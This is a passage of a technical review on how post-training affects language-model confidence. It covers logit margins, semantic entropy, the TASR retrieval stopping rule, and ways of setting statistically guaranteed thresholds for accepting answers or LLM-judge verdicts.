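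In Meta's own instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold still separated right from wrong answers fairly well. About 49% of the right answers passed it, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables contradict each other. One table gives the base version of Mistral 7B an overall accuracy of 52.3%, which is higher than the accuracies another table gives for the two datasets that make up the total (28.5% and 45.1%).

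### When every sample agrees

Huang and colleagues do report that one ranking, by semantic entropy, almost disappeared. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning. It is zero when all the answers fall into one group and grows as they spread out. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruct models. The main text doesn't break these averages down by model, but a related finding supports them. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to the questions that instruct models had got wrong with high confidence, the model repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases.

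Post-training can weaken the ranking by giving many questions the same score. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten responses to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a model trained with human feedback. For 40% of the questions, all ten responses were grouped as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

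Liu also compared models before and after post-training. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten matching responses to 1.0% of the questions, and the instruct version to 28.5%. In Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, the share was 0% before post-training, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tülu 3 it was only 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model. These shares do not measure ranking, only how often all ten responses match.

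The usefulness of token entropy also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.724, and answering only the more certain half of the problems raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, its overall AUROC was 0.52. The ranking was useful in 12 of the dataset's 24 categories and reversed in the other 12. Some of the reversals may be noise, because Liu used another language model to mark the answers, and its agreement with the dataset's reference answers was only moderate.

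### Measuring the ranking

A test of ranking needs enough wrong answers, and recent models often give few. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares OpenAI models on 108 diagnostic questions. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873). This is weak evidence against the correlation that Plaut and colleagues found, because GPT-4.1 mini gave only four wrong answers. Each one accounts for a quarter of the pairs in the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the result by 0.25.

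*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) therefore reports an AUROC only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers. On one set of specialist examination questions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors for a meaningful estimate. Another model, Microsoft-Decision-1, had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. Models from 2026 can therefore still be severely overconfident and rank their answers well.

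The confidence interval around a measured AUROC shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so 64 times as many answers make it about eight times narrower. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for one method on 10,541 answers, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.89. On 164 TruthfulQA answers, the same method had an AUROC of 0.6, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.7. By the usual approximation, 200 right and 50 wrong answers are enough to measure an AUROC of 0.75 to within about 0.07.

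The case for relying on a ranking is strongest when it uses the answer-token probabilities of accurate models on multiple-choice questions. Even then, a fairly accurate model can rank its answers poorly, as SOLAR and Mixtral do. The case is much weaker when confidence comes from agreement between samples or from the first token before a long solution. None of the before-and-after comparisons of AUROC isolates the effect of RLHF, so they don't establish how much of a ranking RLHF generally preserves. A user has to test the exact version of the model on the intended kind of question, measuring confidence at the same point in the response as in actual use.

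## What a logit margin measures

One way to rank a model's answers is by logit margin, the top token's logit minus the runner-up's. Computing it requires only two log-probabilities, and it can still distinguish answers whose probabilities all round to 1. A sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the answer is right.

### The top token's share against the runner-up

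Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the top token and the runner-up. The margin $m$ is $\log(p_1/p_2)$, so $e^{-m} = p_2/p_1$. The sigmoid of the margin is therefore

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \frac{1}{1+p_2/p_1} = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

The sigmoid of the margin is the top token's share of the top two tokens' combined probability. Since $p_1 + p_2$ cannot exceed 1, this share is at least $p_1$. For the logits 5, 2, 3 and 1 from the first section, the margin is 2 and its sigmoid is 0.88, while the top token's probability is 0.83.

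The difference can be much larger. Suppose a model has to name the year of a battle and each year is one token. It gives one year a probability of 0.30 and each of 14 other years 0.05. The top year's margin is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$, and the sigmoid of that margin is 0.86, almost three times the model's probability for that year.

The margin alone sets only a loose lower limit on $p_1$. No other token can be more probable than the runner-up, so with $K$ possible tokens

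$$p_1 \ge \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}}$$

With a margin of 2 and four possible tokens, $p_1$ lies between 0.71 and 0.88. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the lower limit is below 0.0001. Multiplying the sigmoid of the margin by $p_1 + p_2$ recovers $p_1$ exactly, so it helps to record that sum along with the margin.

Even $p_1$ is only the probability of the next token. The prompt, the answer format and the model's training all affect how much $p_1$ differs from the probability that the answer is true.

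### Probability on tokens left out

Many confidence scores compare a few tokens chosen in advance and ignore the rest. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability this can leave out. It tested P(True), a method that prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, as implemented in the open-source library lm-polygraph. On 500 MMLU questions, three Qwen3 models gave the tokens "True" and "False" a median combined probability of at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$. The most likely next token was usually one of the letters A to D.

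Although both tokens were very unlikely, the probability of "True" relative to "False" was still useful for ranking the models' answers, with an average AUROC of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. The library's default score, the log-probability of "True" alone, was not informative, with AUROCs of 0.503 and 0.473.

That did not hold in another of their experiments. A model read a short note and a multiple-choice question, then chose one of five numbers to forecast how many of 100 readers with only that note would answer correctly. A forecast based only on the relative probabilities of the five numbers had an average AUROC of 0.493, no better than guessing. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 0.615. The total probability on the chosen tokens can be a sign of this problem even without labelled answers, but labelled answers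 are needed to check whether the score still ranks correctly.

A margin over the whole vocabulary always includes the most likely token, even if that token is not a possible answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measures how likely instruction-tuned models are to reply with a bare number when asked to choose one. With a range of 30 numbers, this probability was between 0.211 and nearly 1 in the settings kept for the main analysis.

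### One answer in several forms

When a model divides its probability among wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", the margin understates the model's confidence in that answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. If a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.48 and "PC" 0.46, the margin is only 0.04, although the two wordings have a combined probability of 0.94.

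Lettered options avoid most of this, but a letter with a leading space and the same letter without one are different tokens. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer questions on 240 reading passages, switching between the two forms changed the highest-scoring option on 4 to 9 passages, depending on the model. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that alternative forms cannot change the chosen option if their total probability is smaller than the difference in probability between the top two options. Even then, they can change the margin.

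*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) groups answers by meaning and defines the margin as the difference in probability between the two most common meanings. This counts different wordings of the same answer together, but does not guarantee calibration. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that confidence over meanings is calibrated in base models that give short answers, but does not predict this for post-trained models.

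### Preferences for letters and positions

Some models favour a particular answer letter, whichever option it labels. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open models, rotating the options of each question so that every option appeared once at each letter. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the correct answer was at the best letter than when it was at the worst.

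In one example, Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had to choose whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered A in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when heat was option A. In the other three orders, A received 56%, 56% and 68% of the probability on the four letters, and the letter for heat received the rest. The margins for these wrong answers were about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.75.

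If a letter preference adds $b_A$ to the logit of A and $b_B$ to the logit of B, it adds $b_A - b_B$ to the margin when A leads B and subtracts it when B leads A. This can change how questions rank, and no increasing function of the margin can undo it.

A small margin, like those in the radiator example, is a useful warning. Ok and colleagues measured the margin between the two highest letter probabilities with the options in their original order. They compared pairs of questions, one whose answer changed when the options were reordered and one whose answer stayed the same. For the median combination of model and benchmark, the question whose answer changed had the smaller margin in 85% of pairs. The figure was 70% when the stable questions were limited to those with the same wrong answer in every order. A threshold on the margin is therefore better at removing unstable answers than at removing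 consistent mistakes.

One way to reduce the bias is to divide each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's general preference for that letter. This lowered the 16.7-point difference to 9.6 points but hardly changed how many questions had an unstable answer. Another way is to ask each question with the options in two opposite orders and multiply each option's two probabilities. This adds the two margins between any pair of options, so a preference that falls steadily from A to D cancels. This method lowered the difference to 8.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added stability came from consistent mistakes.

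Ok and colleagues found less evidence of the problem in three closed OpenAI models, which they could test only through written replies. Changing the order altered 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Terra's, about as many as repeating the same question did (1.7% and 6.2%). For GPT-6 Luna, changing the order altered 21.0% of answers and repeating the question altered 16.8%.

### When the first token is not the answer

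Developers often measure the margin at the first token of a reply, but that token may not state the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", whose first token, "A", looks like option A.

In the forecasting experiment by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, the prompt contained a quoted multiple-choice question followed by a request for the forecast. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter answering the quoted question. In one reply, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. A logit margin at the first token of that reply measures the model's preference for A and is not directly connected to the forecast of 50.

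In longer solutions, the first token is usually an opening word such as "First" or "Let". Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made models begin their solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems with tokens they would rarely choose. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its preferred first token an average probability of 0.995 and the 20th most likely about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, a difference of about 15 in log-probability. The model solved 96.66% of the problems when it began with the preferred token and 96.63% when it began with the 20th.

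In the base version of the same model, accuracy fell from 70.01% to 55.30%, so its preference among openings was somewhat related to correctness. The instruction-tuned model solved nearly all the problems, so the choice of opening could make little difference to its accuracy. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

Kim and No suggest one way that training makes a solution's opening more certain. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a solution, so a correct solution makes its opening more probable even if the opening contributed nothing. In their GRPO training, the probability of the most likely opening rose steadily.

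When a prompt asks for only an answer letter, the mismatch can be very small. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, scoring the most probable option instead of the returned answer changed accuracy by at most one question or case in all but one test condition.

### Different scales in different models

The same logit margin can mean different things in different models, because its scale depends partly on the rewards and the KL penalty in post-training.

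Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, report margins for three instruction-tuned models that answered the same sets of questions using retrieved passages. The table shows each model's average margin, the sigmoid of that margin, and the F1 score after one passage. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average margin | Sigmoid of the average | F1 after one passage |
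|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4.66 | 0.991 | 48.9 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 3.71 | 0.976 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.50 | 0.9999 | 35.5 |

Gemma had by far the largest margins and the worst answers. A raw-margin cut-off that suits Qwen would probably accept too many of Gemma's answers. The models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from post-training.

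### TASR, a stopping rule for retrieval

TASR (Training-Free Adaptive Stopping Rule) decides when a system should stop retrieving passages and accept an answer. A search program ranks passages by relevance to a question. In round one, the model answers using only the top passage, and each later round adds the next passage, up to five. Every round requires another call to the model, so stopping early saves money, but stopping too early may leave out a passage the model needs.

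The model writes a short answer after the word "Answer:" and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. Kieback and colleagues calculate the margin at the first non-space token after "Answer:". This avoids introductory phrases, but the first token may still be uninformative. For example, the first token of "The Tempest" can be "The", which also begins many other titles.

#### Margins and stated confidence

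To tune the rule for Qwen, they used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Five rounds per question gave 500 answers. The average margin was 6.71 nats for correct answers and 3.96 nats for incorrect ones. A nat is the unit for a difference between natural logarithms.

The sigmoid of 3.96 is 0.98. This can't be the chance that an answer in that group was right, since all of them were wrong. It is also higher than the average of their sigmoids if the margins vary, because the sigmoid flattens as the margin grows. If half the wrong answers had a margin of 0.5 and half had 7.42, the average margin would be 3.96, but the average sigmoid would be only 0.81.

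The margin was still useful for ranking. When Kieback and colleagues sorted the 500 answers by margin into five equal groups, accuracy rose with the margin from each group to the next. Some of this pattern may come from pooling the rounds, since the model was right more often in later rounds and its margins may have grown too.

The stated confidence was much less useful, because it was 5 out of 5 in 96.5% of cases. By round four, every answer in the Qwen tuning data had a 5, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. After calibration, the Brier score was 0.199 for the margin, 0.235 for stated confidence and 0.246 for an uninformative baseline. These scores are a fairer comparison than the one Kieback and colleagues use to report that the margin separates right answers from wrong ones 40 times better. They divide the difference in average margin between the two groups,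 2.75, by the difference in average stated confidence, 0.07. This ratio has little meaning, because the margin and the five-point rating are on different scales.

The paper attributes the collapse of stated confidence to instruction tuning and RLHF, but it tested no base models. The prompt also contributed, since asking for the confidence rating before the answer reduced the share of 5s to 62.7%. With this prompt, a threshold on calibrated stated confidence gave the best stopping rule, but the answers were worse, and F1 after five passages fell from 69.4 to 63.8.

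#### A calibrator for each round

Among Qwen's answers with a stated confidence of 5, accuracy rose from 0.442 in round one to 0.643 in round five. Nearly all answers had this rating, so this accuracy rose mostly because the model improved as it saw more passages. The same rating therefore meant a different chance of being right in each round.

A margin could have the same problem, so Kieback and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic regression for each round and model, using 100 labelled answers each time. It converts the margin into an estimated probability that the answer exactly matches the reference. TASR stops when the model repeats its previous answer and this estimate is above 0.25:

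$$\text{stop in round } r \quad\text{if}\quad a_r = a_{r-1} \;\text{ and }\; g_r(m_r) > 0.25$$

Here $a_r$ is the answer in round $r$ after removing differences such as capitalization and punctuation, $m_r$ is its margin, and $g_r$ is the function fitted for that round. Because $g_r$ never decreases, it does not improve the ranking within a round. It only sets a suitable cut-off on the raw margin for each model and round, so the 0.25 can stay the same for all of them. In the three-model comparison above, the calibrated averages were 0.52 for Qwen, 0.49 for Devstral and 0.42 for Gemma, so Gemma had the lowest estimates despite having the largest raw margins.

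One HotpotQA question asked which 1979 film of a Shakespeare play featured the poet who wrote *Whale Nation*. Given one passage, the model answered "Titus Andronicus", with an estimate of 0.30. A rule based only on the margin would have accepted this wrong answer. The next passage described the right film, and the model changed its answer to "The Tempest", with an estimate of 0.81. It gave the same answer in round three, with an estimate of 0.80, and TASR stopped.

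A cut-off of 0.25 would be very low if it were the only test of an answer, but it can work here because the model also has to repeat the answer. Kieback and colleagues chose the value by hand, and cut-offs between 0.20 and 0.35 gave similar results.

#### How well the rule works

The main test used 300 questions for each of the three models on each of two datasets, HotpotQA and a similar one. The best possible stopping point in the table is the first round in which the model was right, but a real system cannot identify that round.

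| Stopping rule | Average F1 | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always three rounds | 53.98 | 3.00 |
| TASR | 57.40 | 3.13 |
| Always five rounds | 60.52 | 5.00 |
| Best possible stopping point | 65.26 | 1.61 |

Giving five rounds to a random 6.5% of questions and three to the rest would also use an average of 3.13 calls and score about 54.4. TASR scored three points higher. Most of its gain over three fixed rounds came from Gemma, whose F1 rose an average of 8.59 points, compared with 1.46 for Qwen and 0.23 for Devstral. Gemma used 4.10 calls per question on one of the datasets, so extra passages explain part of its gain.

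Outside the main test, TASR mostly matched three fixed rounds with a similar number of calls. On three sets of questions that required searching a much larger collection, it averaged 55.01 F1 with 2.98 calls, compared with 54.33 F1 for three fixed rounds. Only one of the nine combinations of model and question set showed a statistically significant gain. Tests with other search methods and with Nvidia's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra gave a few more significant gains and no significant losses. The rule and its 0.25 cut-off stayed the same throughout, and the calibrators were fitted on the original tuning data, not on the new collections.

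These results provide little evidence of how good the margin is, because the rule's performance comes mostly from requiring a repeated answer. Without the margin, the rule would stop on a repeated wrong answer, before the needed passage had appeared, in about 3% of cases. With the margin cut-off, roughly half of these cases ended in correct answers in later rounds.

In a pilot with 50 questions, correctness correlated more strongly with the 10th percentile of the margins at all the answer's tokens (0.60) than with the first-token margin (0.38). Yet using margins from the whole answer changed the rule's F1 by no more than 0.22. A better confidence value may therefore add little when another condition already determines most of the decisions.

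#### A worse Brier score and better decisions

Kieback and colleagues also compared a separate calibrator for each round with a single calibrator for all rounds, across 18 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The separate calibrators had a slightly worse Brier score (0.195 against 0.192) but a higher F1 (59.0 against 57.9).

These results can both hold because the Brier score depends on every estimate, while the stopping rule depends only on which estimates are above 0.25. Suppose half the answers have a 20% chance of being right and the other half 80%. One calibrator estimates these as 0.26 and 0.80, and another as 0.05 and 0.65. The first has the better Brier score because its estimates are closer to the true probabilities, but only the second correctly puts the weaker answers below 0.25.

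The evidence that this happened in TASR is suggestive but not strong. The difference in Brier score is only 0.003, and a rule that stops later can raise F1 just by using more passages. Kieback and colleagues report F1 scores for this comparison but not the number of calls.

### Access to log-probabilities

All of these methods require log-probabilities, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that commercial interfaces rarely provide the token probabilities of answer options. Kieback and colleagues used open models on servers that returned the five most likely tokens at each position, and warn that TASR may not transfer to services that hide log-probabilities.

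The log-probabilities a user needs depend on which confidence value they compute. A margin uses only the top two tokens, so a list of the five most likely tokens is enough. Comparing "True" and "False" may require the log-probability of a token with a probability of one in ten billion, which such a list would almost never include. If a service returns only the top token's probability $p_1$, the runner-up's probability is at most $1 - p_1$, so the margin is at least $\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$. For $p_1 = 0.9$, this lower bound is about 2.2.

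When a service returns only text, a user can measure agreement between sampled answers instead, but this is much coarser than a margin. Ten answers will all agree 82% of the time if each has a 98% chance of being the most common one, and 99.9% of the time if that chance is 99.99%. Access to margins can also differ between models from the same provider and change with a new version, so a developer should check the current documentation for the exact model before setting a threshold.

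## Setting a threshold from labelled answers and keeping it valid

A developer who can obtain a confidence value still has to decide how high it must be for an answer to pass. After post-training, the value is a poor guide to how likely an answer is to be correct, so the developer has to set the threshold using answers that people have marked right or wrong. Those answers come from one model, prompt and mix of questions, and changing any of these can make the threshold invalid.

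### From a sorted list to a cut-off

The labelled answers should be a random sample from the intended use, produced with the model version, prompt and settings that will run in practice. The developer sorts them by confidence and, at each candidate cut-off, counts how many answers pass and how many of those are wrong. Each cut-off gives one point on the risk–coverage curve. The table shows five points for an invented set of 500 labelled answers.

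| Cut-off | Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 20% | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.97 | 200 | 40% | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 60% | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 80% | 30 | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| None | 500 | 100% | 75 | 15.0% | 17.9% |

If reviewers have time to check 20% of the answers, the cut-off is 0.75, because 80% of answers reach that value. This **quantile cut-off** fixes coverage, which depends only on the confidence values, so setting it requires no labels. Labels are still useful for measuring the error rate among accepted answers, which here is 7.5%.

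A **risk cut-off** limits the error rate and lets the amount of review vary. For a limit of 5%, the observed error rates suggest a confidence threshold of 0.90, which leaves 40% of the answers for review.

When questions get harder, a quantile cut-off that the developer recalculates every week keeps the reviewers' workload constant but lets more errors through. A risk cut-off left at 0.90 instead sends more answers to review, provided the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

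### How many labels a guarantee needs

The 4.0% error rate at 0.90 is only an estimate from 300 answers, and the true rate could be above 5%. The last column of the table gives the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, a standard bound for proportions. If $k$ of $n$ accepted answers are wrong, the limit is the error rate $R$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^{i}(1-R)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

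With no errors, the left side is $(1-R)^n$, so $R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This gives 5.03% for 58 answers and 4.95% for 59. A developer therefore needs at least 59 accepted answers, all correct, to bound the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. One error in 100 gives a limit of about 4.7%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the same bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate as BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

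The bound assumes that the answers are independent and that the developer chose the cut-off before seeing their labels. It also applies only to accepted answers, so at 40% coverage the developer would need to sample about 148 answers at random to get 59 that pass. Once the cut-off is fixed, the developer can save effort by labelling only answers above it.

A good cut-off can easily fail such a small test. If its true error rate is 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 answers is $0.97^{59}$, or about 17%. Larger samples allow some errors. The limit stays below 5% with one error in 93 answers, five in 208 or ten in 336. A cut-off with a true error rate of 3% passes the test with 336 answers slightly more than half the time. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 answers, even if none of them are wrong.

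### Trying several cut-offs on the same labels

Each test has a 5% chance of passing a cut-off whose true error rate is just above the limit. A developer who tests many cut-offs and keeps whichever passes is more likely to accept one that exceeds the limit. With 20 independent tests of such cut-offs, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Cut-offs on the same list share most of their answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

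The simplest remedy is to label a second set of new answers. The developer can use any method to choose a cut-off from the first set, and the ordinary bound applies if only that cut-off is tested on the second.

With a single set of labels, the developer can use the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of cut-offs. For the five cut-offs in the table, each test must use 99% confidence. The upper limit then rises to 6.5% at 0.99 and 5.7% at 0.97, so no cut-off meets the 5% limit.

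Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) note in *Trust or Escalate* that Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for selective prediction uses this correction. They replace it with **fixed-sequence testing**, which allows every test to use the full 95% confidence level. The developer lists the cut-offs in advance, tests them from strictest to loosest until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. In the table, 0.99 and 0.97 pass and 0.90 fails, so the cut-off is 0.97.

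Testing the cut-offs in order limits the chance of choosing one whose error rate is too high. Suppose 0.90 is the first cut-off on the list whose true error rate is above the allowed maximum. The procedure can choose 0.90 or any later cut-off only if 0.90 passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the strictest cut-off must accept enough answers to be able to pass. With only ten accepted answers and no errors, the upper confidence limit on the error rate is 26%, and the procedure stops without choosing a cut-off.

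The number of labelled answers needed for a correction grows slowly with the number of tests. Badshah and colleagues use two thresholds for a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage, so they also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. With 100 candidates for each threshold there are 10,000 pairs, and bounding the error rate below 5% would take 238 accepted answers without an error, about four times the 59 needed for a single pair.

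**Conformal risk control** avoids the correction by limiting a different quantity. It applies to losses that can only fall as the cut-off rises, such as the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong. With $N$ labelled answers and a limit $\alpha$, the developer lowers the cut-off as long as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted} + 1}{N + 1} \le \alpha$$

In the table this fraction is 13/501, or 2.6%, at 0.90 and 31/501, or 6.2%, at 0.75, so a limit of 5% puts the cut-off between 0.75 and 0.90. That is more permissive than 0.97, partly because the limit applies to all answers and not just the accepted ones. The guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over many possible sets of labels. Jung and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and earlier conformal ones. Their method limits the chance that a developer's particular set of labels leads to a bad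 cut-off.

### Twenty labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues had a more modest goal in their abstention experiment, which was to maximize a score that gave a model one point for a right answer, none for declining, and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. For each model they chose the cut-off on answer-token probability that earned the most points on 20 random labelled questions, then applied it to the rest. The table shows points per 100 questions for six of the 14 models, with and without the cut-off, and the share of questions declined.

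| Model | Penalty of 1 | Declined | Penalty of 2 | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 → −1.1 | 81.5% | −112.9 → −2.7 | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.6 → 21.4 | 14.7% | −25.1 → 7.7 | 66.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.0 → 38.4 | 2.4% | 7.1 → 15.8 | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 → 38.8 | 30.8% | 1.7 → 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 → 56.8 | 0.0% | 35.2 → 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 → 73.6 | 9.6% | 60.0 → 65.2 | 9.6% |

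Over all 14 models, the average score rose from 17.7 to 25.6 with a penalty of one and from −23.5 to 13.7 with a penalty of two. Accurate models gained little with a penalty of one, because declining then helps only when an answer is more likely wrong than right, and a cut-off could isolate few such answers from these models.

The large gains of the weakest models are little evidence that their confidence values rank answers well, because a model can score zero by declining every question. After the cut-off, Falcon 7B scored slightly below zero under both penalties, and five of the 14 models scored below zero with a penalty of two. GPT-3.5 Turbo is better evidence for the ranking, because its score rose from 1.7 to 27.0, far above zero.

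More labels helped only a little. With a penalty of two, the average score rose from 11.9 with 10 labelled questions to 13.7 with 20 and 15.2 with half of the questions. But a cut-off chosen from a small sample can lower the score. On ARC-Challenge with a penalty of one, the cut-off made Mistral 7B decline 40.2% of the questions, and its score fell from 41.9 to 35.2.

Twenty labels can improve an average score, but they can't support a strict limit on errors. Even if all 20 answers passed the cut-off and were right, the upper limit on the error rate would be 14%.

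### Thresholds for language-model judges

Much recent work on guaranteed thresholds concerns language-model judges, which developers use to compare or grade other models' answers. Here the label is a human preference, and an error is a judgement that differs from that of most people who compared the same answers.

Jung and colleagues tested several ways of choosing a threshold on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. They wanted judges to agree with people on at least 90% of the accepted comparisons. They ran each method on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 labelled comparisons to set the threshold and the rest to test it.

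Accepting every GPT-4 Turbo judgement with confidence of at least 0.9 met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Choosing the loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled comparisons succeeded in 47.5%. This is roughly as expected, since without a margin for chance the true agreement rate is about as likely to be below the target as above it. The full method, with fixed-sequence testing and a permitted failure rate of 10%, succeeded in 90.8% of runs. Its coverage was 55.7%, compared with 57.7% for the threshold chosen without a margin.

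The full method also used three judges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the statistical correction. Mistral 7B judged each pair first. If it was not confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then, if needed, to GPT-4 Turbo. The two cheaper models made more than half of the accepted judgements.

Jung and colleagues also replaced the usual confidence values with the judge's average probability over five prompts, each containing example preferences from a different human annotator. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this lowered the ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. The higher AUROC matters more here because a better ranking lets more judgements pass at the same error limit.

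### When higher confidence does not mean fewer errors

Jung and colleagues justify starting with the strictest threshold by observing that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. Two papers from 2026 argue that this often isn't true of judges, and that the guarantee then fails. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with a target of 85% agreement on four datasets and two sequences of three judges. At least 90% of runs should have met the target. The table gives the share that did, using the averaged probabilities from Jung and colleagues' method.

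| Dataset | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 37.0% |

On HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the plain probability of the judge's answer did not meet the target in any of the 1,000 runs with either sequence. It also accepted more judgements than the averaged probabilities did, with coverage of 58.6% and 72.3%.

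The guarantee of fixed-sequence testing does not require confidence values to rise steadily with agreement, although Jin and colleagues blame these failures on values that do not. If the thresholds and their order are fixed in advance and the test cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the chance of choosing a bad threshold stays at or below the permitted level for any ranking.

A bad ranking should reduce coverage instead. Suppose 8 of the 100 answers above 0.99 are wrong, and 22 of the 900 between 0.90 and 0.99. The error rate above 0.90 is 3%, with an upper confidence limit of about 4.1%, so a developer who had chosen 0.90 beforehand could use it if the maximum allowed error rate were 5%. Fixed-sequence testing fails at 0.99, so it stops there and accepts no answers.

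Some of the shortfall may arise because the experiments judge success by the observed agreement rate on test cases. If the true agreement rate is 86% and a run accepts 500 test cases, the observed rate falls below 85% about a quarter of the time. That could explain a success rate near 74%, but not one of zero. A sequence of three judges also has three thresholds, each with its own chance of failure. The labelled data may also differ from the test data, or the thresholds may not have been tested in a fixed order. The experiments do not show which of these explanations apply.

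To address this, Jin and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 3,000 further examples per dataset. The network turns the judge's probabilities under different example prompts into a single confidence value, and training penalizes it for ranking a disagreement above an agreement. For Qwen2.5 72B on HH-RLHF, this raised the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.713. Success rates rose in all eight combinations of dataset and judges, but on HH-RLHF they reached only 51.6% and 42.8%, so the guarantee still did not hold there.

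Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, study judges that pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With more candidates, the judge divides its probability among more options, and its top probability becomes a less reliable sign of agreement. They compared agreement rates at 20 confidence thresholds and counted the pairs of thresholds in which the stricter one had lower agreement. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, going from 5 candidates to 20 raised the share of such pairs from 14% to 34% (a random order would give 50%) and lowered the share of runs that met the agreement target from 82% to 50%.

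Their solution has two stages. The judge first ranks all the candidates, and the labelled data determine how long a shortlist must be to include the human favourite at least 90% of the time. With 999 labelled cases, the shortlist length is the 900th of the favourites' ranks, sorted from best to worst. If that rank is 3, the shortlist is the judge's top three. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist, and a threshold on that answer's lead over the others limits the error rate of this stage to 10%. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement.

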